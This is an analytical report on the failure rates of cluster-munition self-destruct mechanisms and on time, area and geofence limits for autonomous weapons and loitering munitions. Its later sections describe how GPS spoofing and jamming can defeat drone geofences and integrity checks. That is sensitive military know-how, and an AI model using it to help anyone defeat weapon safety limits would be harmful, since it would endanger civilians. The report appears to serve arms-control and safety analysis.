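Whatever the cause, the backup seems to have performed poorly in Lebanon. About half the duds there were armed, compared with fewer than one in ten in Norway, so both mechanisms had failed in roughly 5 per cent of all bomblets used in Lebanon. If the backup worked three times out of four, as it did in the test, the impact mechanism must have failed in about a fifth of all bomblets. The backup may instead have done worse than in the test, and the data are not enough to tell which happened.

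### What the makers and armies claimed

IMI told an Australian Senate inquiry in February 2007 that the M85 had a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06 per cent. That rate counts only armed duds. The Norwegian test gives about 0.1 per cent by the same definition, so IMI's figure was not absurd as a test result. But Norwegian People's Aid notes that IMI compared this figure with rates of 20 to 40 per cent for American bomblets, which seem to have included all duds. The comparable figure from Lebanon is about 5 per cent, more than 80 times what IMI claimed.

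British commanders in Iraq in 2003 assumed a bomblet failure rate of 0.74 per cent. A Norwegian bomb-disposal specialist who worked there remembered two to four duds per shell, or 4 to 8 per cent, but nobody kept systematic records. Later British tests gave a rate of 2.3 per cent. The Ministry of Defence combined this result with those of earlier acceptance tests and reported 1.9 per cent. Britain continued to argue that a treaty should ban only bomblets without a fail-safe mechanism.

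Switzerland argued that the results from Lebanon did not apply to its M85s because it had modified them. But according to the study, minor design changes would not affect most of the causes of failure it found. Norway, whose policy allowed a failure rate of no more than 1 per cent, extended a moratorium on its own stock after the 2006 test.

### Why clean trials mislead

Suppose each mine fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* mines in a row all work is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If a tester sees *n* successes and no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on *p* is the value at which such a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance:

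(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. The upper bound is therefore about 3/*n*, and showing a failure rate below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 clean trials. Any failure along the way raises the number, as an annex by Norwegian People's Aid shows:

| Failure rate to rule out | No failures | 1 failure | 2 failures | 3 failures |
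|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 | 773 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 | 7,752 |
| 0.06% | 4,992 | 7,905 | 10,491 | 12,921 |

The Pentagon tested easily enough mines. None of the almost 67,000 was left live, so the upper bound on the share left live is about 0.0045 per cent, well below the one in 10,000 the Pentagon claimed for self-destruction alone. But that bound applies only to similar mines in conditions like those on the proving ground. More tests on the same ground would have tightened the bound, but would not have made it more relevant to Kuwait.

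Test ranges differ from battlefields in ways that are expensive to fix. According to Army manuals cited by GAO, self-destructing mines become less reliable on sand, vegetation, hillsides, snow and hard surfaces. Norway once planted spruce trees on its range to see whether they would catch bomblets. None did, but many bomblets later got caught in olive trees in Lebanon. Ageing is even harder to reproduce. Leon Springer, who ran the US Army's fuze office, told a 2007 Red Cross meeting that no test can adequately replace actual ageing.

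Failures also cluster, so the trials are not independent. In 1990 American testers found two production lots of artillery bomblets with dud rates above 40 per cent. Testers could run three thousand trials on a good lot without a failure and learn nothing about lots as bad as those two. When a defect affects a whole lot, the useful sample size is the number of lots tested, which may be very small.

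Backups are particularly hard to test because they act only when something else has failed. Norway fired 9,408 M85 bomblets and saw how the backup behaved in only 35. Showing that the backup fails less than 1 per cent of the time would take 299 successes in a row, which would mean firing about 80,000 bomblets at the same rate. Testers could get an answer much sooner by disabling the impact mechanism, but this would measure how often the backup fails in bomblets that are otherwise sound. The failure rate that matters is the one in bomblets that already have a fault.

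### From a mine's timer to a drone's software

The failure rates themselves do not apply to autonomous weapons. Many M85 bomblets failed because a spinning shell ejected them hard enough to crush their fuzes, and a winged, powered loitering munition goes through nothing similar. A loitering munition may also transmit its condition during flight, and crews can recover some models after a test to find out what went wrong, whereas a failed bomblet usually leaves little to examine.

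The problem of shared parts does carry over. If a drone's time limit runs on the same computer as its target search, a crash of that computer can disable both, much as a jammed slide disables both of the M85's mechanisms. A separate timer is little help if it depends on the same battery or has to send its order through the same faulty circuit. Testers would also need to report how often each backup was needed, since thousands of flights in which nothing went wrong provide almost no evidence that the backup works.

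The cost of testing makes failure rates harder to estimate. Norway could fire more than 9,000 bomblets because each shell held 49. Norwegian People's Aid judged that running enough live tests to be statistically meaningful would be prohibitively expensive for sensor-fuzed weapons, and the same is probably true of large loitering munitions. After 30 flights without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is still about 10 per cent.

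Simulation is cheaper and lets a developer run the software millions of times, but running one scenario 3,000 times may amount to a single trial. Copies of a program have the same bugs and, given the same inputs and starting state, will normally make the same mistake, whereas mines from the same factory can differ because one has a cracked powder column. The 3/*n* rule would apply if testers drew their scenarios at random from the situations the drone will meet in war, but nobody has a list of those, and an enemy will look for the ones the testers missed. A software update can also make earlier trials irrelevant, while a mine's timer stays the same between manufacture and deployment.

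## Limits on how long and how widely a weapon may search

A mine stays where it lands, so a timer can limit the danger it poses. A weapon that searches for its own target moves through an area, and it could attack any vehicle, ship or radar it passes by mistake. Before launch, its users can restrict the type of target it may attack, when and where it may search, and how many attacks it may make. They can also decide what it does if it finds no target.

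*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) found that people set the permitted targets, place and duration for every autonomous weapon that existed at the time. The study was a joint project of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The limits are much tighter for some weapons than for others.

### A missile with a search box

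Brimstone is a 50-kilogram missile that British aircraft fire at armoured vehicles. According to CSIS, a Washington think tank, the original version can search a pre-programmed "kill box" for vehicles beyond the aircraft's line of sight. *The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon* (Mulholland, 2006), a briefing by an RAF squadron leader, lists the data loaded into the missile before launch: the target's position, an attack mode and three distances along the flight path.

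The missile flies the first stretch without searching. At the start-search distance, its radar begins to sweep the ground and classify what it detects. If the missile identifies a target, it tracks and attacks it. The search ends at the stop-search distance, and a missile that has found no target destroys itself at the self-destruct distance. The debris falls to the ground, so the crew also needs to know who is under that point.

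The search limits can be set as distances because the missile cannot circle. At 400 metres per second, a plausible speed for a supersonic missile, a 4-kilometre search lasts ten seconds, which leaves little time for the situation on the ground to change.

Each missile can attack only once, so the crew limits the number of attacks by choosing how many missiles to fire, up to 12 from one jet. In point mode the missiles all search the same area, and in area mode they search different ones. In column mode each missile attacks a different vehicle in a line. Army Technology, a trade publication, reports that the missile's software makes it less likely that two missiles hit the same vehicle.

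In RAF trials in 2005, 21 of 22 Brimstone missiles hit. This measures how well Brimstone finds targets, but not how often it would attack a bus, since Mulholland mentions no civilian vehicles on the range. Even if each of the 22 missiles had flown past one bus and ignored it, the true error rate could be as high as 13 per cent.

The manufacturer later added laser guidance, which lets a person mark the target. MBDA's *Brimstone* (2017) advertises this "operator-in-the-loop" capability as a way to meet restrictive rules of engagement, and still offers the fire-and-forget mode. This suggests that a search box alone did not satisfy commanders under strict rules.

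### A cruise missile that looks for one building

Storm Shadow is a 1,300-kilogram cruise missile with a range of more than 250 kilometres. Planners choose a particular fixed target before launch, so it is not an autonomous weapon in the sense used here. But it still has to recognise the target, and it needs a rule for what to do if it can't. As it approaches, an infrared seeker compares the view ahead with a stored picture, according to MBDA's *Storm Shadow/SCALP* (2019).

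UK Defence Journal's *The use of Storm Shadow missiles by Ukraine* reports that Storm Shadow diverts to a crash point if it cannot locate its target. MBDA's data sheet does not mention this feature, so the evidence for it is weaker than for Brimstone's self-destruct distance. The idea is sensible because planners with maps and time can choose emptier ground than the missile would hit by chance. But the crash point must be within range on the remaining fuel, and the missile must still be able to determine its own position.

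A seeker that matches a picture can confirm that the right building is there, but not who is inside. Boulanin and colleagues give the example of a house that stops being a lawful target once enemy troops no longer use it. The house may look exactly the same in the seeker's image, and according to UK Defence Journal, nobody can change Storm Shadow's target information during flight.

### A drone that waits for radars

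Brimstone's crew has to enter a target position, whereas IAI advertises that operators can launch the Harpy, the radar-hunting drone from the ceasefire example, without prior intelligence on the target's location. The Harpy therefore has to search longer and more widely, so safety depends heavily on the restriction to radars. Far fewer civilian objects transmit like an air-defence radar than look like a military lorry. However, airports and merchant ships also have radars, and a frequency band doesn't show what is next to the antenna. The IAI brochure gives no maximum search time and does not mention what the drone does if no radar transmits.

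The Mini Harpy searches for less time than the Harpy, but for a much broader range of targets. It adds a camera to the radar seeker, and IAI advertises automatic search and engagement of stationary and moving targets "of all types". Janes' *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition* gives its endurance as 120 minutes, against nine hours for the Harpy. In the same article, an IAI executive says it waits in the air for a target to appear instead of relying on a precise reference point. Whether two hours of looking for many kinds of target is safer than nine hours of looking for radars depends on how many civilian objects the drone could mistake for a target.

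### How exposure adds up

A simple model shows how these limits work together. Let *d* be the density of civilian objects that the weapon might confuse with a target, *w* the width of the strip its sensor covers, *v* its speed and *t* its search time. The number of civilian objects it meets is

*N* = *d* × *w* × *v* × *t*.

If a weapon examines *N* objects and wrongly identifies each as a target with probability *e*, the expected number of wrong identifications is *N* × *e*. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *e*)^*N*.

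If a drone flies at 100 kilometres per hour and its sensor covers a strip one kilometre wide, it searches 50 square kilometres in half an hour. Over countryside with two civilian vehicles per square kilometre, it would encounter 100 vehicles in that time. If it wrongly identifies 1 per cent of them, it would make one error on average.

| Search time | Civilian vehicles met | Expected errors | Chance of at least one error |
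|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 25 | 0.25 | 22% |
| 15 minutes | 50 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 30 minutes | 100 | 1 | 63% |
| 1 hour | 200 | 2 | 87% |
| 2 hours | 400 | 4 | 98% |

Halving the search from 30 to 15 minutes halves the expected number of errors, but the chance of at least one error falls only from 63 to 39 per cent. If the drone is likely to make an error in the first 15 minutes, many of the errors in the next 15 will be its second or third. When errors are rare, halving the search time almost halves the chance of at least one error.

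A time limit can't make up for poor recognition. To keep the chance of an error to 1 per cent, this drone could pass only one civilian vehicle, which would take 18 seconds on average. To search for half an hour at the same risk, it would need an error rate of one in 10,000 per vehicle. By the 3/*n* rule, demonstrating that rate would take about 30,000 independent trials without an error.

Limits on each weapon are not enough when many are used together. In the model, a missile that searches a strip one kilometre wide and four kilometres long over the same countryside meets eight vehicles and has about an 8 per cent chance of making an error. Twelve such missiles with separate search areas meet 96 vehicles, which brings the chance of at least one error back up to 62 per cent.

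### What a cap on attacks does

A drone with one warhead can act on only one of the wrong identifications the model counts, which limits the harm however long the drone searches. The chance of a wrong attack during the half-hour search is still 63 per cent if the drone meets no real target. If the drone could attack twice, the chance of at least one wrong attack would be the same, but the average number of wrong attacks would rise from 0.63 to 0.90.

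Real targets reduce the chance that the drone attacks a civilian vehicle, because it may use its only warhead on one of them first. If there are four tanks at random places in the 50 square kilometres, and the drone recognises each with a probability of 80 per cent, that chance falls from 63 to about 21 per cent. A single-warhead drone is therefore most dangerous to civilians where there are no real targets, which is a good reason not to send one out on a vague suspicion that the enemy is in the area.

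### What the model leaves out

The calculation treats every civilian object as a new and independent risk, but a loitering munition often circles over the same ground. In half an hour over a box of ten square kilometres, it would scan the same 20 vehicles five times each. If every scan carries a fresh 1 per cent risk, the chance of an error is still 63 per cent, so the smaller area does not reduce the risk. If the software instead classifies the same tractor the same way every time, the chance is only 18 per cent. The real figure is probably between the two, because a tractor looks different from another angle but is still the same shape.

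Errors can also depend on conditions that affect a whole mission. Suppose a drone's seeker makes no errors in clear weather but wrongly identifies 10 per cent of civilian vehicles in snow, and it snows on one mission in ten. The average error rate is still 1 per cent. Only about 10 per cent of missions include an error, instead of 63 per cent, but each snowy mission produces around ten errors. A cap on attacks is most valuable on those missions, but it would help less with a swarm of drones running the same software, because each drone has its own warhead and they would tend to make the same mistake.

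Density can also change after launch. A road that was empty when the commander approved the mission may fill with people fleeing the fighting. If the number of civilian vehicles per square kilometre rises from two to 20, the drone meets as many in three minutes as the commander expected in half an hour.

The commander's knowledge of the enemy also goes out of date. Just Security describes a drone swarm sent against a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. When the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. Because the commander approved an attack on a formation, it is unclear whether the drones may now hunt for the tanks one by one, even inside the original search area.

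If the tanks drove off at 30 kilometres per hour, after 20 minutes they could be anywhere within ten kilometres, an area of about 314 square kilometres. After 40 minutes the area would be four times as large. The drone in the model would need more than three hours to search even the smaller area. If the commander keeps the search area small, the drone will probably fail to find the tanks, but enlarging it exposes many more civilians. Sending another reconnaissance aircraft may be better than either option.

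The model also leaves out attacks on correctly identified targets that nobody wants to attack any more, such as the radar in the ceasefire example. A shorter search makes these attacks less likely too.

### The case for limits, and the trouble with square kilometres

The ICRC (2021) objects that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the attack. The user has to judge the attack in advance, from what is known at launch. Boulanin and colleagues argue that this judgement is lawful only if its assumptions still hold when the weapon strikes. Limits on time and area make that more likely. The study treats the attack as beginning when somebody activates the weapon, because everything in its area that fits the target description is in danger from then on. On this view, a weapon that searches for nine hours is attacking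 for all nine hours. Other lawyers think the attack begins only when the weapon detects or selects a target.

Preset limits also work without a radio link or an alert supervisor. The study notes that an enemy can jam the link and that people are poor at watching a machine that rarely needs them. But it concludes that limits on the weapon will seldom be enough by themselves in a changing battle, and that most uses also need human supervision and measures to keep civilians away.

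Some experts at the project's 2019 workshop expected better technology to reduce the need for limits. The model partly supports this view, since a drone with an error rate 100 times lower could search 100 times as long for the same expected number of wrong identifications. But better recognition would not stop a weapon from attacking after a ceasefire, or from attacking a correctly identified tank whose crew is trying to surrender.

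A harder objection to answer is that minutes and square kilometres are poor measures of danger, because a small area can contain far more civilians than a large one. For example, a town centre of four square kilometres might contain 1,000 civilian vehicles, while 10,000 square kilometres of sea might contain ten civilian ships. If a weapon searches each area once and misidentifies 1 per cent of what it meets, the expected number of errors is ten in the town and 0.1 at sea, even though the sea area is 2,500 times as large.

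Boulanin and colleagues find that no single combination of limits suits every situation, and that the permissible area and duration depend on the weapon and where it operates. Warships are military by nature, so they are easier to specify in advance as targets than bridges, whose status depends on how people use them. A single maximum for all weapons, say 30 minutes and 50 square kilometres, would be too strict for some searches at sea and far too loose for a town.

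A commander could limit exposure directly by deciding how many expected errors are acceptable, then calculating the permitted search time from the density of civilian traffic and the weapon's error rate. But commanders may not have those two numbers, and people eager to launch could choose optimistic ones. Counting objects also treats them as equally important, although one ship might be a ferry with 1,000 people on board. A fixed time limit is cruder, but it is easier to check and doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of civilian traffic.

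The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (June 2026) calls for binding limits on the types of target and on the geographic scope, duration, situations and scale of use. Limits on situations partly answer the objection about towns and open sea, because they allow stricter rules where civilians are likely to be present. A limit on scale could address the case of the 12 missiles that each stay inside their own small box.

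## Geofences and what false positions do to them

A missile like Brimstone flies a known line, so its crew can limit its search by setting a few distances along that line. A drone that circles for hours needs a geofence, a boundary that works from any direction. But a geofence works only if the drone's position reading is correct. Most drones get their position mainly from satellite signals, which an enemy can block or forge.

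### How a drone checks a fence

*Defining a Good Geofence for UAS*, a NASA presentation by Hayhurst, Dill and colleagues, divides geofencing into four steps: loading the limits, navigating within them, identifying an impending violation, and acting to avoid it.

A geofence is usually a polygon, which the drone stores as a list of corner points with a minimum and maximum height. An error of one hundredth of a degree in a corner's latitude moves that corner by 1.1 kilometres, so the list needs as much checking as the software. A circle is simpler, because the drone only has to compare its distance from the centre with the radius. But as *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2021) notes, a circle cannot fit tightly around a complicated shape. A circle around a long strip of border would include a large area of the neighbouring country.

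The drone can use ray casting to test whether it is inside a polygon. The software draws a line from the drone's estimated position, in any direction, to a point far outside the polygon, and counts how many edges the line crosses. Each crossing takes the line from inside to outside or the reverse, and the line ends outside, so the drone is inside if the count is odd and outside if it is even. This works even for polygons with deep notches. If the line passes exactly through a corner, careless code may count two crossings or none.

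Geofencing software also has to look ahead, because detecting that the drone has already left the fence is too late. The software described in *EU H2020 Gauss project. Geo-Fencing Software System* (2019) projected a virtual cone in the direction of flight. If a restricted object came within the cone, the software showed the operator a red "STOP" and generated a stop message for the flight controller.

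A drone's options at the boundary depend on the type of aircraft. *GPS-Triggered Adaptive Trajectory Control and SDR-Based RF Jamming for UAV Geofencing* (2026) proposes reducing a drone's speed and height as it approaches, so that both reach zero at the fence. A quadcopter can do that, but a winged loitering munition has to keep moving to stay in the air, so it must turn.

### How much room a turn needs

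Suppose a winged drone is flying straight at the fence. It covers some distance before it reacts, and then it needs room to turn until it is flying parallel to the boundary. Its position estimate may also be wrong. The warning margin *M* is therefore

*M* = *v* × *t* + *v*² / (*g* tan *φ*) + *kσ*,

where *v* is the speed, *t* the reaction delay, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and *φ* the angle of bank. The middle term is the radius of a level turn. The last term is the typical position error *σ* multiplied by a safety factor *k*. With a typical error of 10 metres and a factor of three, the allowance is 30 metres.

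At 50 metres per second, with a two-second delay and a 30-degree bank, the margin is 100 + 441 + 30, or about 570 metres. The turning radius grows with the square of the speed, so faster drones need far more room:

| Speed | Reaction distance | Turning radius | Error allowance | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m/s | 50 m | 110 m | 30 m | 190 m |
| 50 m/s | 100 m | 441 m | 30 m | 571 m |
| 100 m/s | 200 m | 1,766 m | 30 m | 1,996 m |

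These figures assume still air. A wind of 10 metres per second blowing towards the fence would push a drone flying at 50 metres per second nearly 170 metres further. If the airframe can withstand the load, a steeper bank of 60 degrees would reduce the turn radius to 147 metres.

The margin takes up much of the area inside a small fence. If the drone had to stay 570 metres from every edge of a box two kilometres across, it would be left with a square 860 metres wide, too narrow to fly a full circle at that bank angle. A margin that varies with the direction of flight takes up less space, because a drone flying parallel to an edge can safely come much closer to it.

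### Fences on movement and fences on attack

A commander might let a drone cross a wide corridor but allow attacks only in a small area at the end of it.

A fence on movement has to make the drone do something at the boundary, such as turn, land or crash, and each of these carries some risk. A fence on attack only has to prevent the attack, so it needs no turning room. It also has an obvious fail-safe setting, which is not to attack if the drone can't establish that the target is inside the fence.

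The geofence should apply to the target's position rather than the drone's, because a drone inside the boundary can detect a tank outside it. The drone estimates the target's position by adding the target's measured direction and distance to its own position, and both measurements contain errors. At a range of five kilometres, a pointing error of one degree moves the estimate by 87 metres. A seeker that detects radar signals, like the Harpy's, measures direction much more easily than distance, so it may be unable to determine which side of the boundary the radar is on. The target can also move during the attack. A lorry travelling at 20 metres per second covers 300 metres during a 15-second dive, so the software should keep checking until the drone can no longer break off.

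### NASA's independent fence

Most commercial drones run the geofence on the autopilot's computer and use the autopilot's sensors. *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria*, by Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues, points out that if the autopilot fails, the fence fails too. It describes Safeguard, a separate NASA-built unit with its own position sensors. Safeguard is a form of runtime assurance, in which a simple, well-tested monitor can overrule more complicated software.

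Safeguard draws three boundaries. The drone must never cross the hard boundary. The terminate boundary lies inside it at a distance *ε*, the farthest the drone could travel after losing power. The warning boundary lies further in, at *ε* multiplied by an adjustable factor greater than one. At the warning boundary, the autopilot can still turn the drone away. If the drone reaches the terminate boundary, Safeguard treats it as out of control and triggers a separate device, which may cut the motors or release a parachute. Both distances grow and shrink with the drone's speed.

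The software tests each position both by ray casting and by winding number, which is the number of times the boundary goes round the drone. Dill and colleagues report that NASA proved many of the component functions mathematically correct. The proofs assume exact numbers, but a computer rounds them, so the engineers ran the code on 500 polygons with 200 test points each and checked that any disagreement with the exact mathematics involved only points very close to an edge.

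In *SAFEGUARD Progress and Test Results for A Reliable Independent On-board Safety Net*, Young, Dill and colleagues describe test flights of Safeguard over NASA's Langley campus in Virginia. They programmed an eight-rotor drone to fly along a road at eight metres per second into a no-fly zone above a junction. Safeguard's warning made the drone turn back three times. It got closer to the zone on the later approaches because it had lost speed and needed less room. In another flight, the team simulated a failed autopilot that did not respond to any command, including the warning. Safeguard made the drone land before it reached the zone.

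NASA later tested real terminations, using a small explosive cutter to sever the motors' power cable. *Safeguard with Autonomous Navigation Demonstration Technical Closeout Report* (Geuther, Glaab and colleagues, 2020) describes a campaign of 48 flights. In one of them, an unplanned fault provided a more convincing test than the planned one. The team had meant to fly a six-rotor drone at the boundary, but when the operator switched to automatic flight, it surged upwards, began an emergency landing and drifted downwind towards another edge. The safety pilot tried to regain control, but Safeguard cut the power first, and the drone came down inside the boundary.

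That drone landed about six metres further downrange than a simple calculation predicted, and a second drone about three metres further, because of wind and lift from propellers that were still spinning. Those are large errors for falls that covered only 15 to 18 metres. They would matter more for a weapon. A drone that loses power while flying at 50 metres per second at a height of one kilometre would travel about 700 metres horizontally before hitting the ground, ignoring drag and wind.

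Two successful terminations are also weak evidence of reliability. The team had rehearsed with eight flights in which the signal lit a lamp or cut a dummy wire. Even if all eight of those triggers worked, making ten successes in total, the true failure rate could be as high as 26 per cent.

### Who can change the fence

Whoever controls a geofence's software can remove the fence. DJI, the Chinese drone maker, introduced its geofence in 2013. The drone compared its satellite position with a map of no-fly zones, warned the pilot, and would not enter restricted airspace (Fortune, 2015).

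On 13 January 2025 DJI began to replace its American no-fly zones with "Enhanced Warning Zones", after making similar changes in Europe the year before. The app still warns pilots but no longer stops them from flying over airports, nuclear power plants or wildfires, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*. DJI (2025) argued that regulation had matured and that final responsibility belongs to the operator. In a statement quoted by Newsshooter, the company said its system had always been "an educational – not an enforcement – tool", although the old system had prevented drones from entering some areas. The change took only an app update. An army could make the same change to its own weapons, and might have strong reasons to during a war.

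A network operator can also impose limits from outside the weapon. *Russian drones use Starlink, but Ukraine has plan to block their Internet* notes that SpaceX uses geofencing to restrict where its Starlink satellite internet works. The company has also taken steps to stop Ukraine's military from using the service with drones. Russian forces obtained terminals on the black market and mounted them on their own drones, which they used against trains, a major supply road and airfields.

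In late January 2026 Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked SpaceX for help, and the company temporarily limited the speed at which Starlink terminals would work over Ukraine. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, gives the limit as 75 kilometres per hour, and Meduza (2026), a Russian news site in exile, gives it as 90. Either limit would cut off fixed-wing attack drones in flight but spare most of Ukraine's small quadcopters (DroneXL, 2026). Ukraine also drew up a "white list" of approved terminals, which Fedorov said were working, according to The War Zone's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk’s Starlink Restrictions*. The Institute for the Study of War judged that the block, which it dates to 1 February, was already reducing Russia's ability to attack Ukrainian supply lines.

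A drone's crew cannot edit a limit that the network enforces. But the network only cuts the connection, and what the drone does next depends on its own programming. A remotely piloted drone may miss or crash without the link, while an autonomous weapon that doesn't need it would continue its mission.

### Jamming hides a position, spoofing replaces it

Satellite navigation works by timing signals from several satellites. These signals are so faint when they reach the ground that even a modest transmitter can jam them. A jammed receiver usually stops reporting a position, so the drone can at least detect the loss, and its designers can decide in advance how it should respond.

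A spoofed receiver reports a position that looks normal but is wrong. If a spoofer shifts the reported position five kilometres west while the drone with the 570-metre margin flies east towards its fence, the drone gets its first warning about 4.4 kilometres outside the real boundary, even though the fence software has worked correctly. The 30-metre error allowance covers ordinary inaccuracy. An allowance large enough for this attack would take five kilometres off each side of the permitted area, leaving nothing of a box ten kilometres across.

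The enemy can also make a drone that is inside its permitted area calculate a position outside it. The drone may then turn back, hold its fire or cut its motors, depending on how its geofence is programmed.

Receivers often compare the signals from different satellites, a check called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring. *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (2025) describes it as a way to alert pilots to inconsistencies. The check is good at detecting one faulty satellite among several sound ones, but a spoofer that forges all the signals can make them agree with each other. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) models an attack that avoids triggering the check in this way.

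Small shifts in reported position are even harder to notice. According to *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026), most defences ignore errors below about ten metres, because ordinary satellite navigation is no more accurate than that. A geofence with a 30-metre margin can allow for such an error. But in a swarm, each drone steers by its neighbours' positions, so a small error in one drone's position can cause others to collide.

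### A false signal at White Sands

*Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes how a University of Texas team tested a spoofer on a drone at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico on 19 June 2012, at the invitation of the Department of Homeland Security. The target was the university's own Hornet Mini, a helicopter of about ten pounds, in its standard configuration. It hovered about 60 feet above the ground, and the spoofer was on a hilltop 620 metres away.

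The spoofer first matched its false signals to the real ones to within a few metres at the drone's antenna, then made them slightly stronger, and the receiver began to follow them. When the operator made the receiver report that the drone was rising, the autopilot descended to compensate, and a safety pilot had to stand by to prevent a crash.

The drone measured its height with an altimeter rather than satellite navigation. But its software also used the satellite measurement of vertical speed to predict height, and false speed data was enough to make the drone descend. A second sensor gives little protection if the software lets false data influence how it combines the two.

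Shepard and colleagues considered it difficult to control somebody else's drone finely but easy to make it crash. In the demonstration, the spoofer's operator needed to know the drone's true position to within metres at every moment, and would also have had to estimate where it was trying to go. They estimated that more than 100 university researchers could build such a spoofer from scratch in a year, and that a commercial signal simulator would be enough to confuse a drone's navigation. That confusion may be enough for an enemy to get a weapon across a geofence.

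### The drone that landed in Iran

In December 2011 Iran displayed an almost intact RQ-170 Sentinel, an American stealth surveillance drone. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*, an unnamed Iranian engineer claimed that Iran had jammed the drone's communications, which forced it onto autopilot. Iran then fed it false coordinates, he said, so that it landed in Iran while its navigation system showed it at its base in Afghanistan. He said its underside was damaged because the altitudes of the two places differed by a few metres.

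Dawn reported that the Sentinel was programmed to fly back to its base if the data link failed, which fits the engineer's account. But American officials said the drone lost contact with its controllers and came down in Iran by itself, according to the News Tribune. Ragan reported for SecurityWeek that General Norton Schwartz, then head of the US Air Force, said the service knew the cause and that Iran had nothing to do with it. The Air Force did not release the details.

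Shepard and colleagues call the Iranian claims "highly questionable", since the drone should have used encrypted military signals, which are extremely hard to forge. They mention a conjecture that could make part of the story plausible. If the drone switched to civilian signals whenever it lost the military ones, Iran could have jammed the military signals and forged the civilian ones. Neither government has published the flight data, so the case is not good evidence that anybody has captured a military drone by spoofing. The conjecture is still useful to designers, because a backup that accepts less secure signals gives the enemy a reason to jam the secure ones.

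### Attack drones over the Baltic states

The evidence from 2026 is better, although it does not settle exactly what happened to each drone. On 7 May two Ukrainian drones entered Latvia from Russia and hit a fuel depot in Rēzekne, 40 kilometres from the border, damaging four empty tanks and injuring nobody. Latvia's defence minister resigned after the strike. Höller (2026) reported in *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* that Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said Russian electronic warfare had deliberately diverted the drones from targets in Russia.

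Similar incidents continued through the year. At least four drones strayed into Baltic airspace in the night before 11 November, during Ukrainian strikes on Russia, according to Sytas and Golubkova's *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (2026). Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, has counted 39 Ukrainian drones in Estonian airspace on 12 days, and six of the drones fell on Estonian territory, according to Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026). One hit the chimney of a power plant.

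Herem listed several possible causes, including human or technical mistakes in setting the routes, electronic interference and physical damage from Russian air defences. He had no confirmed explanation for a drone that reached Estonia on 11 November through Lithuania and Latvia. Ukraine has an interest in blaming Russia for drones that land in allied countries, so Sybiha's statement is weaker evidence than a recovered flight log would be.

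Even if electronic warfare was responsible, it may not have involved spoofing. A drone that has lost its satellite signals and steers only by compass and airspeed will drift with any wind it cannot measure. A crosswind of 10 metres per second would carry it 36 kilometres off course in an hour, almost the distance from the border to Rēzekne. Russia could therefore have caused drones to enter Latvia without choosing where they went.

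Herem also said that Ukraine had used thousands of drones against Russian targets near Estonia in the same period, so probably no more than about 2 per cent had strayed into Estonia. That may be a good rate for an attacker, but 39 armed or damaged aircraft still entered a country that was not at war. A geofence along the Estonian border, stored in each drone, would have caught some kinds of route-planning mistake but would not have stopped a drone whose receiver wrongly placed it over Russia.

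### Four defences

A drone with an array of several small antennas can reduce its sensitivity in the direction of a jammer while still receiving satellite signals from the rest of the sky. Jamming power falls with the square of the distance, so an array that weakens the jamming by a factor of 100 cuts the jammer's effective range by a factor of ten, for example from 50 kilometres to five.

An array can also detect spoofing, because real signals come from many directions while a single spoofer's signals all come from the same one. But each array can suppress signals from only a limited number of directions, so an enemy can respond with more jammers. Arrays also add weight and cost, which matter for a drone that will be used once.

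A satellite can authenticate its signal with a cryptographic signature that a spoofer cannot produce. Military signals in effect already have this protection, but civilian GPS does not, according to *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*. Shepard and colleagues noted that the designs under discussion in 2012 would have checked each satellite's signal only once every five minutes. In that time, a drone flying at 50 metres per second covers 15 kilometres.

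Authentication does nothing against jamming. It also only partly protects against an attacker who records genuine signals and retransmits them with a delay, since the signatures are real. Secret keys are a further problem for armies, because expendable drones regularly come down in enemy territory, where the keys could be recovered.

**Inertial navigation.** Accelerometers and gyroscopes track the drone's movement from its last known position without receiving any signal, so nobody can jam or spoof them. Their errors accumulate instead. If an accelerometer has a constant error *b*, the position error after time *t* is about

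½ × *b* × *t*².

An accelerometer error of one thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity puts the calculated position off by 18 metres after one minute and about 1.8 kilometres after ten. The drone would use up its 30-metre allowance in 78 seconds. An accelerometer 100 times better would extend this to 13 minutes, if the gyroscopes were equally good. A gyroscope that drifts by one degree per hour adds a further error of about 1.7 kilometres after ten minutes, because the system starts to count part of gravity as forward movement. This error grows faster than the accelerometer's.

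A well-designed fence would therefore widen its margin the longer the drone goes without a reliable position. After ten minutes on the cheaper accelerometer alone, the drone in the example would need to stay about 2.3 kilometres from the boundary instead of 570 metres.

Inertial sensors also expose crude spoofing, such as a satellite position that jumps five kilometres in a second. A spoofer can avoid detection by shifting the position slowly. A false acceleration no larger than the sensor's own error could move the reported position by five kilometres in 17 minutes. Many drones also use satellite data to correct their inertial sensors continuously, so the false position gradually distorts the readings that should have exposed it.

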